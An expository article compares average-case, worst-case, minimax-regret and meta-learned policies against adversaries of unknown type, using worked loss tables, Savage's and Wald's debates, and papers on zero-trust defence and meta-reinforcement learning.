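# Choosing between average-case, meta-learned and worst-case robust policies when the adversary's type is uncertain

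## The decision problem and the three kinds of policy

A defender, a card player or a planner often has to choose a policy before knowing what kind of adversary they face. Decision theory, game theory and machine learning all study this problem, and three kinds of policy recur as answers. An average-case policy minimises expected loss over the possible adversaries, weighted by how likely each one is. A worst-case robust policy minimises loss against whichever adversary would hurt it most. A meta-learned policy combines a starting point with an adjustment rule, trained together over many adversaries so that a few observations of a new one are enough to tune it. Two separate choices distinguish these policies: what to optimise, and whether the policy may change once evidence about the adversary comes in.

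### An account that an intruder may control

Ge, Li and Zhu (2023), in *Scenario-Agnostic Zero-Trust Defense with Explainable Threshold Policy*, study an administrator who looks after one account on a network. At every time step, an intruder may try to take over the account by deceiving its owner or exploiting an unknown software flaw. The administrator can leave the account alone or reset it, which removes the stored credentials and may force an intruder out. The administrator cannot see who controls the account, only whether a detection system raises an alert. In the baseline simulation, the system flags an intruder 90% of the time and a legitimate user 10% of the time. The penalty is 15 per step for doing nothing while an intruder holds the account, 10 for resetting it in that situation, and 3 for resetting it when a legitimate user holds it.

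If the administrator knew the intruder's abilities, they could keep a trust score, the probability that a legitimate user controls the account, and update it by Bayes's rule after every alert or period without one. Under mild assumptions, the best rule is then to reset whenever the score falls to some threshold, so a single number between 0 and 1 specifies the whole policy.

The right threshold depends on the intruder. Four probabilities describe the threat: that an intruder survives a reset, captures a legitimate account during a reset, stays undetected while the administrator does nothing, and captures the account in that time. A stealthier intruder calls for a higher threshold, which means resetting at milder suspicion, but the administrator has to choose the threshold without knowing how stealthy the intruder is.

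### Types, priors and losses

Those four probabilities make up the intruder's type. A type is a possible kind of adversary, defined by its aims, abilities or behaviour, and hidden from the decision-maker. The term goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, whose *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) analyses games whose players do not know one another's payoffs, such as two firms setting prices without knowing each other's costs. Analysing such a game directly leads to an endless regress, in which one firm must consider what it expects the other's costs to be, what it thinks the other expects its own costs to be, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this by adding a random draw before the game. The draw selects every player's type from a probability distribution that all the players know, and each player then learns only its own type. The prior here is the set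 of probabilities that the decision-maker assigns to the adversary's types before play.

Computer scientists have since broadened the idea of a type. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) treat a type as a complete behaviour, a black-box program that takes in the history of play and returns a probability for each action. Such a type can learn and change over time.

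A policy is a rule that maps what the decision-maker has observed to an action or a random mix of actions. A fixed policy does not change with what the observations reveal about the type; an adaptive policy does. "Fixed" is easy to misread here. An administrator with a fixed threshold of 0.6 still responds to alerts, because each alert lowers the trust score and may trigger a reset. But the threshold stays at 0.6 whether the run of alerts points to a clumsy intruder or an expert. (Strictly, the formula for the score contains the type's own probabilities, so an administrator who does not know the type has to compute the score with guessed ones.)

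This kind of adaptation is useful only because the type is hidden. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) recall the standard result that in a known environment whose current state is visible, some policy that depends only on that state is optimal. When the environment is uncertain, the best policy generally has to use the history, which contains evidence about which environment it is.

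Loss is whatever the decision-maker wants to keep low, such as money lost, damage or missed detections. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, write it as L(c, s), the loss from action c when the true state of the world is s. Here the state is the adversary's type. They point out that when different actions are best in different states, it is logically impossible for someone who does not know the state to minimise loss. The decision-maker can only look for a reasonable rule, and people can disagree about what is reasonable.

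One candidate is the minimax regret rule, which picks the action or policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the loss suffered minus the loss of the best choice for the type actually faced, L(c, s) − min L(d, s), where d runs over all available actions. Kleine Buening and colleagues explain why one might prefer this rule to minimizing the worst-case loss. If nature may choose any environment, it can choose one in which every policy earns nothing, and the worst case then no longer separates good policies from bad ones. Regret counts only the part of the loss that a better choice would have avoided.

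### Adversaries that see the policy first

An attacker can often watch or probe a defence before striking. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows with a small example that commitment can help the leader. The leader picks Up or Down and the follower picks Left or Right. Up gives the leader 1 against Left and 3 against Right, while Down gives 0 and 2. The follower gets 1 for playing Left against Up or Right against Down, and 0 otherwise. If both move at once, Up is always better for the leader, so the follower plays Left and the leader gets 1. A leader who commits to Down gets 2, because the follower switches to Right. A leader who commits to a random mix of 49% Up and 51% Down averages 2.49, because the follower still plays Right.

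In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the leader has no such advantage. Conitzer notes that the best mix to commit to is the maximin strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. That payoff is the value of the game. The exploitability of any other strategy is how much more than this value an opponent can win by responding as well as possible.

The account problem fits neither model neatly. The game is not zero-sum, because a needless reset adds 3 to the administrator's loss and need not earn the intruder anything. The intruder also doesn't respond to the threshold, since the four probabilities stay the same whatever number the administrator picks. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) does let the attacker respond. It studies attacks on federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model without pooling their data. An attack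 type there consists of an aim, a method and the method's settings, and an adaptive attacker of a given type plays its best response to the defence. How much a published policy helps an attacker depends heavily on whether a type is a set of constants or an opponent that optimises.

### The three objectives

Ge and colleagues write U_θ(π) for the administrator's expected total cost when the policy is π and the intruder's type is θ, with later costs counting for less. The letter p stands for the prior over types, and E for the average over types drawn from p. They then set out three objectives:

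- the average-case policy minimises E[U_θ(π)] over π;
- the meta-learned policy minimises E[U_θ(φ(π, θ))] over π and φ;
- the robust policy minimises sup E[U_θ(φ(π, θ))] over π and φ, where the supremum (sup), in effect the largest value, runs over every possible prior p.

The adaptation rule φ takes the starting policy π and returns a policy φ(π, θ) adjusted for an intruder of type θ. The objective includes only the cost after this adjustment, so π has to be a good starting point but need not perform well against any intruder before it is adjusted. The rule is φ(π, θ) = π − γ∇U_θ(π), a step of size γ in the direction that lowers the cost. The type enters the rule through its effect on cost, so in practice the administrator can estimate this direction from a handful of simulated runs in the new scenario, without observing θ directly.

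With a finite list of types, taking the supremum over priors is the same as guarding against the worst type. For a given π and φ, the expected cost is a weighted average of the costs against the single types, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and a prior that puts all its weight on the worst type reaches that maximum. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) uses the same equivalence for learning tasks in general. The equivalence depends on the prior being chosen after the policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues also treat the game in which nature must choose a prior without seeing the policy, where the worst prior may have to mix several types.

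### Two choices and four cells

The robust objective contains φ, so the policy that Ge and colleagues call robust adapts to the intruder as the meta-learned one does. The two policies differ only in the criterion they optimize. Whether to adapt and which criterion to optimize are separate choices, which together give four combinations.

| | Average-case criterion | Worst-case criterion |
|---|---|---|
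| Fixed policy | minimise E[U_θ(π)] | minimise max U_θ(π) |
| Adaptive policy | minimise E[U_θ(φ(π, θ))]; the usual meaning of "meta-learning" | minimise max U_θ(φ(π, θ)); the "robust" policy of Ge and colleagues |

Their three objectives don't include one for a fixed policy under the worst-case criterion. Their average-case and robust policies differ in both criterion and adaptation, so a gap between them could come from either or both.

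Each cell has a literature, often under another name. The fixed, average-case cell includes the robotics practice of training one policy on many randomised versions of a simulator so that it can cope with all of them. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) contrasts this with meta-learning, which looks for initial settings that work well after an update. The Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium also belongs in the fixed, average-case cell. It is the defence that does best on average over attack types when each type responds optimally. Li and colleagues object to it because it stays fixed even as the attacker's moves reveal the type.

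*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest statement of the adaptive, average-case cell. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial, error and reward. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the learning procedure itself, and its standard objective is an expectation over a distribution of tasks. Being adaptive does not by itself make such a policy safe against a rare type. Collins and colleagues warn that a method of this kind can do arbitrarily badly on rare or difficult tasks. Their remedy keeps the adaptation step but replaces the average over tasks with the maximum, which moves the method into the adaptive, worst-case cell.

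*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) gives a good reason to want both adaptation and caution. In its example, a robot has to put a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, while the farther one takes all sizes. The robot can learn how strongly its motors respond after a few movements, but it cannot learn the peg's size without trying it in a box. A policy that behaved the same way in every setting would ignore what the robot can learn about its motors. A policy that acted on its best guess about everything would sometimes take a large peg to the small-peg box. The paper's method uses a few observations to narrow down what it can and acts cautiously about the rest.

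The two columns are also the ends of a scale. Xie and colleagues optimise the average over the worst fraction α of cases, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. Neither end is obviously right. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six defences against 432 trained attackers. It warns that an agent with good average results may still fail catastrophically against a few attackers, but adds that judging by the single worst result can be too conservative where less is at stake.

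### What the decision-maker knows about the types

In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson uses the usual terms to distinguish three kinds of not knowing. Under risk, the probabilities are known, as at roulette. Under uncertainty, the possible states are known but their probabilities are not, as in a bet on a football match. Under unawareness, some of the possibilities have not occurred to the decision-maker, as with a new technology for cooling the planet.

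The average-case criterion best suits Harsanyi's setting, where both the types and their prior are known. Even when the types are well understood, a known prior is a lot to assume. Albrecht and colleagues report, from a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that Harsanyi's idea was controversial at the time because it assumed that players knew the true distribution of types.

Defenders more often know the possible types of adversary but not the prior over them. An administrator can count the attack groups in a public database, as Ge and colleagues do, but nothing guarantees that the groups they face will appear in those proportions. A difference between the mix of types in training and the mix in use is a distribution shift. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which studies agents that must work with unfamiliar partners, notes that a policy tuned to one prior is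 guaranteed to be optimal only for that prior. A worst-case criterion removes the dependence on the prior but still depends on the list of types.

Types never seen before fall outside the list. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) defines the analogous kind of task as one with zero probability in training but positive probability in use. An average over the listed types gives such an adversary no weight, and a maximum over them also leaves it out, so neither criterion guarantees anything about it without a further assumption. Li and colleagues assume that an attack outside the set the defender knows still resembles a member of that set. The zero-probability definition is weaker than Stefánsson's unawareness, because it also covers a familiar attack that a researcher has held back for testing, not only an attack that nobody had thought of.

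### A two-type loss table

An example with two types and two actions is small enough to work out by hand. A defender inspects a visitor who is either an opportunist or a professional, and chooses between a light check and a heavy one. The entries are the defender's losses, which include both the expense of the check and the damage it fails to prevent.

| | Opportunist | Professional |
|---|---|---|
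| Light check | 2 | 12 |
| Heavy check | 8 | 6 |

The light check is better against the opportunist and the heavy check is better against the professional, so neither can be ruled out in advance. The prior here is the probability that the visitor is a professional, and a fixed policy is the probability of a heavy check. An adaptive policy also requires the same visitor to come back and the two types to behave in observably different ways in the meantime, which the table doesn't include.

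## Theory of fixed policies under average, worst-case and regret criteria

Suppose the defender believes that one visitor in five is a professional and that each visitor comes only once. Let q be the probability of a heavy check. The expected loss is then 2 + 6q against an opportunist and 12 − 6q against a professional, so raising q increases the first loss by as much as it reduces the second. The average, worst-case and regret criteria each select a different value of q.

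### Solutions for a single visit

At a prior of 0.2, the mean loss is 0.8 × (2 + 6q) + 0.2 × (12 − 6q) = 4 + 3.6q. This is lowest at q = 0, so the average-case policy is to check lightly every time.

A defender who guards against the worst type raises q until the two losses are equal, because whenever they differ, a small change in q lowers the larger one. Setting 2 + 6q equal to 12 − 6q gives q = 5/6 and a loss of 7 against either type.

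The best achievable loss is 2 against the opportunist and 6 against the professional, so the regrets are 6q and 6 − 6q. The minimax-regret choice is q = 1/2, where the two regrets are equal.

| Policy | Chance of heavy check | Loss, opportunist | Loss, professional | Mean loss at prior 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 0 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Minimax regret | 1/2 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 3 |
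| Minimax | 5/6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Always heavy | 1 | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 6 |

The minimax mix lowers the worst-case loss by 5 and raises the mean loss by 3. The defender no longer has to consider which type of adversary it will face.

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) gives a formula for two-by-two tables in which both mismatched losses exceed both matched ones. It takes the product of the mismatched losses minus the product of the matched losses, and divides this by the sum of the mismatched losses minus the sum of the matched losses. The result is (12 × 8 − 2 × 6) / (20 − 8) = 7 for the losses here and 36/12 = 3 for the regrets.

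The choice between loss and regret matters only under a worst-case criterion. For a given prior, subtracting each type's best achievable loss lowers every policy's mean by the same amount (2.8 here), so the ranking by mean does not change.

Both mixes also assume that the visitor cannot foresee the draw, though an attacker may know that five checks in six are heavy. Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, distinguish adversaries that can anticipate an algorithm's current random draw from those that know only its past draws. They warn that guarantees based on randomising generally fail against the first kind. In the visitor example, suppose professionals came only when the check was light and opportunists only when it was heavy. With the 5/6 mix, the defender would lose 12 one time in six and 8 otherwise, about 8.7 on average. Checking heavily every time would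 be better, because the defender would never lose more than 8.

### The least favourable prior

The minimax mix doesn't use the prior, but it is an average-case policy for one particular prior, called the least favourable prior. This is the share of professionals, p, that maximises the defender's expected cost when the defender knows p and chooses the best response. A light check costs 2 + 10p on average and a heavy one 8 − 2p. The defender chooses whichever cost is smaller, and that smaller cost is highest where the two lines cross, at p = 1/2, where both checks cost 7.

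At p = 1/2, every policy has a mean loss of 7. The larger of two losses is never below their average, so no policy can guarantee a loss below 7 against both types. The 5/6 mix guarantees a loss of at most 7, so it is minimax.

The same steps work for larger tables. Let V be the lowest mean loss that any policy can reach under the least favourable prior. A minimax policy loses at most V against every type, so its mean loss is at most V under any prior. Under the least favourable prior, its mean loss is therefore exactly V, so it is an average-case policy for that prior. The argument requires the best guarantee of a defender who moves first to equal V, the best result of a defender who sees the least favourable prior. John von Neumann's theory of zero-sum games establishes this equality for finite tables with random mixing.

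The statistician Abraham Wald applied these ideas from game theory to decisions based on data. According to MacTutor, a history-of-mathematics archive, his first paper on the subject already included minimising maximum risk and the least favourable prior. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) used theorems on zero-sum games to prove that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions, even when the loss changes abruptly from one possible state of the world to the next.

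The converse does not hold. At p = 1/2 all policies tie, so the light check is also an average-case policy, but its worst case is 12. A defender who finds the least favourable prior and optimises against it may therefore still end up with a policy that guarantees very little. The same can happen when engineers train a policy against an adversarial prior.

The least favourable prior also shows how cautious a minimax policy is. This defender believes that a fifth of visitors are professionals but, under the minimax policy, acts as if half were. For someone who put the true share at 0.45, the guarantee would add little to the average loss, since a light check would already have an average loss of 6.5.

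### Evidence that changes nothing

Savage thought Wald's form of the minimax rule was indefensible for statistics, and he illustrated this with a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder brings the owner a loss of 1 whatever the state of the old one. Using the old ladder brings a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Suppose the owner can also test the old ladder for free. Because the test can err, an owner who uses the ladder after a good result will sometimes use a defective one, which raises the expected loss in the defective case above 1. A minimax owner therefore buys a new ladder whatever the test shows.

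The reason is that one least favourable prior for the ladder is certainty that it is defective, which no test result can change. In the visitor table the least favourable prior is 1/2, which evidence does change, so a clue to the visitor's type would bring the minimax loss below 7. Whether a worst-case criterion makes a defender ignore evidence depends on the table, and the risk is greatest where one type is worse than the others whatever the defender does.

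Savage's remedy was to apply the minimax rule to regret (which he called "loss", a term that has caused some confusion since). Using the ladder carries a regret of 9 if it is defective, and replacing it carries a regret of 2 if it is sound. Without a test, the owner can at best guarantee an expected regret of no more than 18/11, or about 1.6. With a test that errs one time in twenty, an owner who trusts the result has an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound, so the rule now takes the evidence into account. Wald always wrote the rule in terms of plain loss, though Savage recalls that in conversation he was tentatively sympathetic to the change.

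### Added options and added types

Regret has its own defect, which Savage credits the statistician Herman Chernoff with identifying. Suppose the defender learns that they can also refuse entry, with a loss of 20 against an opportunist and 0 against a professional. The lowest achievable loss against a professional falls from 6 to 0, so the regret of every existing option against a professional rises by 6.

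| | Regret, opportunist | Regret, professional |
|---|---|---|
| Light check | 0 | 12 |
| Heavy check | 6 | 6 |
| Refuse entry | 18 | 0 |

With refusal as an option, the minimax regret policy is to check heavily every time, with a largest regret of 6. Without it, the policy was an even mix of light and heavy checks. Adding refusal therefore doubles the number of heavy checks, even though the defender never refuses anyone. Savage compares this to a customer who switches from one bird to another on hearing that the butcher also has goose. Adding refusal changes neither the average-case policy nor the plain minimax mix.

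Savage accepted the objection and claimed only that minimax regret was a rule of thumb for cases where "best" had no workable meaning. He wrote that nobody he knew of held that it picks out the best act. For a security team, the objection means that the regret policy depends on which countermeasures someone listed, including ones that nobody would use.

Plain minimax can depend just as strongly on the list of types. Suppose the list also includes a saboteur, to whom the defender loses 20 after a light check and 14 after a heavy one. Every policy now does worst against the saboteur, so the minimax defender checks heavily every time and loses 8 to opportunists and 6 to professionals. This choice is the same whether saboteurs are one visitor in ten or one in a billion, although an average-case defender would hardly react to one in a billion.

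Adding this saboteur does not change the regret policy. A light check loses 6 more than a heavy one against the saboteur, just as it does against the professional, so the even mix stays optimal. But a saboteur with losses of 20 under a light check and 5 under a heavy one would raise the share of heavy checks to 5/7. Under either rule, the choice of which types to list determines much of the policy, even though no type is assigned a probability.

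### Capping the worst case

Savage also describes a problem, due to Herman Rubin, in which the minimax rule has a very small advantage in some cases and a noticeably larger disadvantage in others. A statistician tosses a coin n times and estimates its chance of heads under squared-error loss. The usual estimate is the observed proportion of heads. The minimax estimate moves that proportion towards one half by a share 1/(1 + √n) of the distance. With 100,000 tosses, the minimax estimate has the smaller expected error only if the true chance is within about 0.04 of one half, and its advantage there is at most about 0.6%. Its expected squared error is 3.5% larger than the observed proportion's at a true chance of 0.6, and at a true chance of 1 the observed proportion has no error.

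Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise for such cases. The statistician chooses a cap on worst-case loss above the minimax value, discards every procedure that exceeds it, and picks from the rest the one with the lowest mean loss under a guessed prior. In the coin problem, a cap 1% above the minimax value would readmit the plain proportion.

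In the visitor table, capping the worst-case loss at 9 requires 12 − 6q ≤ 9, so q must be at least 1/2. The mean loss, 4 + 3.6q, rises with q, so the defender chooses q = 1/2. This is the minimax regret mix, with losses of 5 and 9 and a mean of 5.8. Lowering the cap by one unit adds 0.6 to the mean, and no policy can meet a cap below 7.

The agreement with minimax regret is a coincidence that depends on the prior and the cap. At a prior of 0.8, the capped defender always checks heavily, because doing so has a mean of only 6.4 and a worst case of 8, which is within the cap. The regret mix does not depend on the prior, so it stays at one half, where its mean is now 8.2. The capped rule uses the defender's belief and limits the damage if that belief is wrong. However, somebody has to choose the cap, and the only mathematical guidance is the exchange rate of 0.6.

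### When the prior is only roughly right

A defender might instead allow for the figure of 0.2 being off by up to d, and minimise the highest mean loss over all priors from 0.2 − d to 0.2 + d. For a share p of professionals, the mean loss is 2 + 6q + p(10 − 12q). This rises with p when q is below 5/6, so the mean loss is then highest at p = 0.2 + d, where it equals 4 + 10d + q(3.6 − 12d).

When d is below 0.3, the term in brackets is positive and heavy checks increase the loss, so the optimal policy is to check lightly every time. When d is above 0.3, the term is negative, and the defender raises q to 5/6, where both types cause the same loss and the prior no longer matters. The policy therefore jumps at d = 0.3 from never checking heavily to the full minimax mix, and further doubt about the prior does not change it.

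The jump occurs because the lines in this small problem are straight. At exactly d = 0.3, every mix of the two policies ties, and at any other d only one of the two is optimal. With a cap, each value between 7 and 12 gives a different mix. For a table like this one, it is therefore easier to get a moderate policy by setting a cap than by using a range of priors.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to make d as large as 0.3. If the defender has recorded 20 past visitors and knows what each of them was, the 95% margin around an observed share of 0.2 is about 0.18. With 100 visitors it is 0.08. A shortage of data is therefore a poor reason to give up the light check here. A change in the mix of visitors could be a better reason, because counts of past visitors don't limit how large that change can be.

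Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst mean loss over a set of probability distributions. The set usually contains every distribution within some distance of an estimate. A distance of zero gives the average-case policy, and a large enough distance gives the minimax policy.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility over the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. While d is below the threshold of 0.3, every prior in the range is below one half and the light check is best under all of them, so anyone who accepts the range has to accept that policy. Beyond 0.3, different priors favor different policies, and the minimax mix is best only for someone who judges policies by their worst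 prior.

### The argument over a single prior

People have long disputed whether it is reasonable to judge policies by their worst case. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it, and had them choose by the worst-case criterion, or maximin principle. Harsanyi, whose random draw of types gives every player a prior to average over, was among the sharpest critics of this approach. In his reply to Rawls, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, he argued that the principle leads to absurd decisions.

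Such decisions are easy to produce. One is the policy dictated by a saboteur who comes once in a billion visits. Savage gives another example, for minimax regret. In the early 1950s, someone offers an even-money bet that internal combustion engines will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. A person following minimax regret would toss a fair coin to decide whether to accept. Almost anyone would rather bet against obsolescence, and what they know about cars is a good reason to do so.

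Savage's deeper argument rests on his sure-thing principle, which implies that a choice between two options should not depend on what happens in states where they have the same result. Plain minimax violates this principle. Suppose a third type of visitor causes the defender a loss of 15 whichever check is used. Both checks then have a worst case of 15, and a minimax defender who must pick one of them is indifferent. If the third type causes a loss of 0 instead, the worst cases are 12 and 8, and the defender strictly prefers the heavy check. The preference has changed because of a type against which both checks give the same result. Savage held that a person who ranks acts consistently and respects the principle has, in practice, assigned probabilities. By the time of his 1971 preface, he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the rival school of statistics.

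The main evidence on the other side is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, retold in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986). Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People are typically indifferent between red and black within each urn, but prefer to bet on urn A. No single prior fits this pattern, because it would have to give red and black each less than an even chance in urn B, and the two probabilities must add up to one.

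A set of priors fits it easily. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, the worst prior for either bet gives a 30% chance of winning, against 50% for urn A. A person who tosses a coin to choose which colour to bet on in urn B wins half the time whatever the urn contains. This is the same kind of hedge as the 5/6 mix, and it explains why randomising appeals to people who distrust their priors but doesn't help those who trust them.

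Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from axioms, as Savage did for expected utility. They keep the usual requirements, such as completeness and transitivity, but weaken the one about mixtures. In the standard theory, a person who prefers f to g must still do so when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same result in every state. They also assume that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. A person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors, the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set. If the set contains every possible prior, the rule is Wald's minimax.

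Each side has a theorem, but they disagree about which axiom to give up. A Bayesian can regard Ellsberg's pattern as a common error. A supporter of sets of priors can answer that consistency is easy to achieve, since a defender who picks a probability of 0.2 arbitrarily still satisfies all of Savage's postulates. The subtitle of *Rationality of Belief* calls Bayesianism "neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality". Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that a person with certain preferences behaves as if they held a set of priors, but, like Savage's, it doesn't determine which priors a defender with little data ought to hold.

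Savage conceded more to minimax than his later verdict suggests. He thought a person could reasonably take the minimax act if they distrusted the probabilities behind the expected loss of some attractive act and were quite sure that the minimax act could lose only a certain small amount. That maximum loss had to be small compared with what the alternatives might lose. In the visitor table, the maximum regret of 3 is half of what either pure check risks, so the example meets this condition only partly.

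Savage also applied minimax regret to groups whose members disagree. Suppose one member of a security committee estimates the share of professionals at 0.2 and another estimates it at 0.8. The first would always check lightly and the second would always check heavily, and each would calculate that the other's policy loses 3.6 more than necessary. An even mix of the two policies lowers this excess loss to 1.8 for both members, and no other policy has a smaller maximum excess loss. Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion carries the same weight whether one member holds it or fifty do. Members can also gain by misreporting what they believe.

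For the visitor table, Savage, Harsanyi, Gilboa and Schmeidler would all check lightly if every prior that anyone on the committee finds credible is below one half. They would disagree only if some credible priors were below one half and others above it.

### Regret without a trusted margin of error

Using a set of priors requires choosing its size, and often no choice can be justified. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) is motivated by this difficulty. Modern machine-learning models often predict well but have no usable bound on their error, so a robust policy built on the formal worst-case bound must cover so many possibilities that its guarantee is worthless. The paper shows that minimax regret, a natural alternative, can protect less well than simply trusting the prediction.

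Their example is siting a hub to serve customers whose locations are known only from a forecast. The cost to each customer is the squared distance to the hub, so a planner who trusts the forecast puts the hub at the forecast's average location. A robust planner moves it towards the centre of the whole region, and a regret planner moves it to the centre of all the possible true average locations. In the instance they work through, the regret location costs more than the forecast's average location if the forecast is right, and its worst-case cost is also higher at every possible size of forecast error.

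The same thing happens in the visitor table when the defender predicts that 80% of visitors are professionals. A defender who trusts this prediction checks heavily every time, losing 8 against opportunists and 6 against professionals, for a mean of 6.4 and a worst case of 8. The regret mix loses 5 and 9, so both its mean of 8.2 and its worst case of 9 are higher. Its only advantage is a lower loss against opportunists, who are rare if the prediction is right. Kurtz and van Parys trace the problem to the benchmark. Ordinary regret compares a policy with the best response to each scenario, including the mild ones, so a planner can give up protection in bad scenarios to reduce losses in mild ones.

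GARO replaces the benchmark with a more cautious one. If the prediction may be wrong by up to d, a policy's adversarial regret is its worst-case cost within that margin minus the lowest worst-case cost achievable by someone who knew d. GARO picks the policy whose adversarial regret stays lowest across all values of d at once, so the planner does not have to choose a value of d.

For the original guess of 0.2, a defender who checks heavily with probability q has an adversarial regret of 3.6q when the guess is exactly right and 5 − 6q when it may be completely wrong. For any size of error in between, the regret is smaller than one of these two values. The two are equal at q = 25/48, or about 52%, which is close to the regret mix. The defender's worst expected loss is then at most 1.875 above what someone who knew the size of the error could have guaranteed. For a guess of 0.8, the two methods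 give different mixes. Under GARO, the defender checks heavily about 90% of the time, with losses of 7.375 and 6.625 and an excess of at most 0.375.

Kurtz and van Parys also examine an older alternative called satisficing. The planner sets an acceptable loss for the case where the prediction is right, then minimises the rate at which the loss grows with the prediction error. A defender with a guess of 0.2 who accepts a mean loss of 5.8 would again choose the even mix, under which each 0.1 of error in the prior adds at most 0.4 to the mean loss, compared with 1 under the light check. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under fairly mild conditions, such a rule always has a solution that is also an ordinary robust policy for some margin of error. For this table the margin is 0.3, where all the mixes tie.

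They report experiments in which GARO gave a better balance of average and worst-case results on new data, but they do not promise that the excess will be small. With a guess of 0.2, the excess is 1.875 on a mean of 4, which is large and slightly more than under minimax regret. Under GARO, the planner also decides in advance how fast the tolerated adversarial regret grows with the error, and the excess depends on that choice too. The 52% figure assumes the same tolerance at every error. If the defender lets the tolerance grow as (1 + d)², a form Kurtz and van Parys use for one version of the hub problem, the share of heavy checks falls to 28%.

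## How a policy is trained to adapt to the adversary it meets

If the same visitor comes back, the defender can adjust its mix of checks using evidence from earlier visits about the visitor's type. The three main ways to use this evidence are to calculate the probability of each type and plan accordingly, to start from a specially trained policy and correct it with a few gradient steps, and to train a neural network whose memory changes with the history of play.

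### Keeping a posterior over types

Suppose professionals try a side door on 60% of their visits and opportunists on 10%, and the defender again starts with a prior of 0.2 that a visitor is a professional. If the visitor tries the door, the defender multiplies each type's prior by the probability that this type tries it, which gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a professional and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for an opportunist. Rescaling these to add up to one gives the posterior probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. If the visitor leaves the door alone, the posterior probability of a professional is 0.1.

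A heavy check has the lower expected loss whenever that probability is above one half. On the second visit, the defender therefore checks heavily if the visitor tried the door (expected loss 6.8) and lightly otherwise (expected loss 3). One visitor in five tries the door, so the mean loss is 3.76, compared with 4 for a defender who ignores whether the visitor tried it. The gain is small because few visitors try the door and two-fifths of those who do are opportunists.

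Planning becomes harder when the defender's own actions affect what they can learn. If the defender could detect an attempt on the door only with a heavy check, using one on the first visit would add 3.6 to the expected loss and save 0.24 on each later visit. The savings would take 15 more visits to offset the added loss, or fewer if later heavy checks also revealed something. For every possible history, a Bayes-optimal policy takes the action with the lowest expected total loss, including the effect of what the action reveals.

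In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) also describe Thompson sampling, a simpler method that draws a type at random from the posterior and acts as an expert would against that type. With a posterior of 0.6 that the visitor is a professional, the defender would check heavily six times in ten, even though checking heavily every time has a lower expected loss. The mean loss on the second visit would be 4.24, worse than without learning. Random choices are useful mainly when different actions reveal different things, which they don't if the defender can see the door under either check. Ortega and colleagues also warn against counting one's own actions as evidence, so a defender who happened to check heavily should not treat that choice as a sign that the visitor is a professional.

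Both methods depend on the prior. If the saboteur makes one visit in a billion, and each attempt on the door is six times as likely from a saboteur as from anyone else, it takes twelve attempts in a row before a saboteur becomes the more likely explanation. A type with a prior of zero never gains probability, whatever it does. Similarly, Ortega and colleagues state that the predictions approach the truth if the true type is among those the learner considers.

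The trust score in the account problem is also a posterior, but over who controls the account, not over the intruder's type.

### Gradient steps from a trained start

Exact posteriors are practical only for fairly simple families of types. Gradient-based meta-learning replaces the posterior with a short burst of ordinary training. The best-known version is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Its training loop has four steps:

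1. Sample a batch of types from the training distribution.
2. For each type, collect some data and take one or a few gradient steps from the current start. This produces a separate adapted policy for each type.
3. Measure the loss of each adapted policy on fresh data from the same type.
4. Move the start in the direction that lowers the average of these losses, discard the adapted policies and repeat.

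After training, the defender carries out only the second step, for the one adversary they face. Using fresh data in the third step keeps training from favouring starting points that merely fit the few observations used for adapting.

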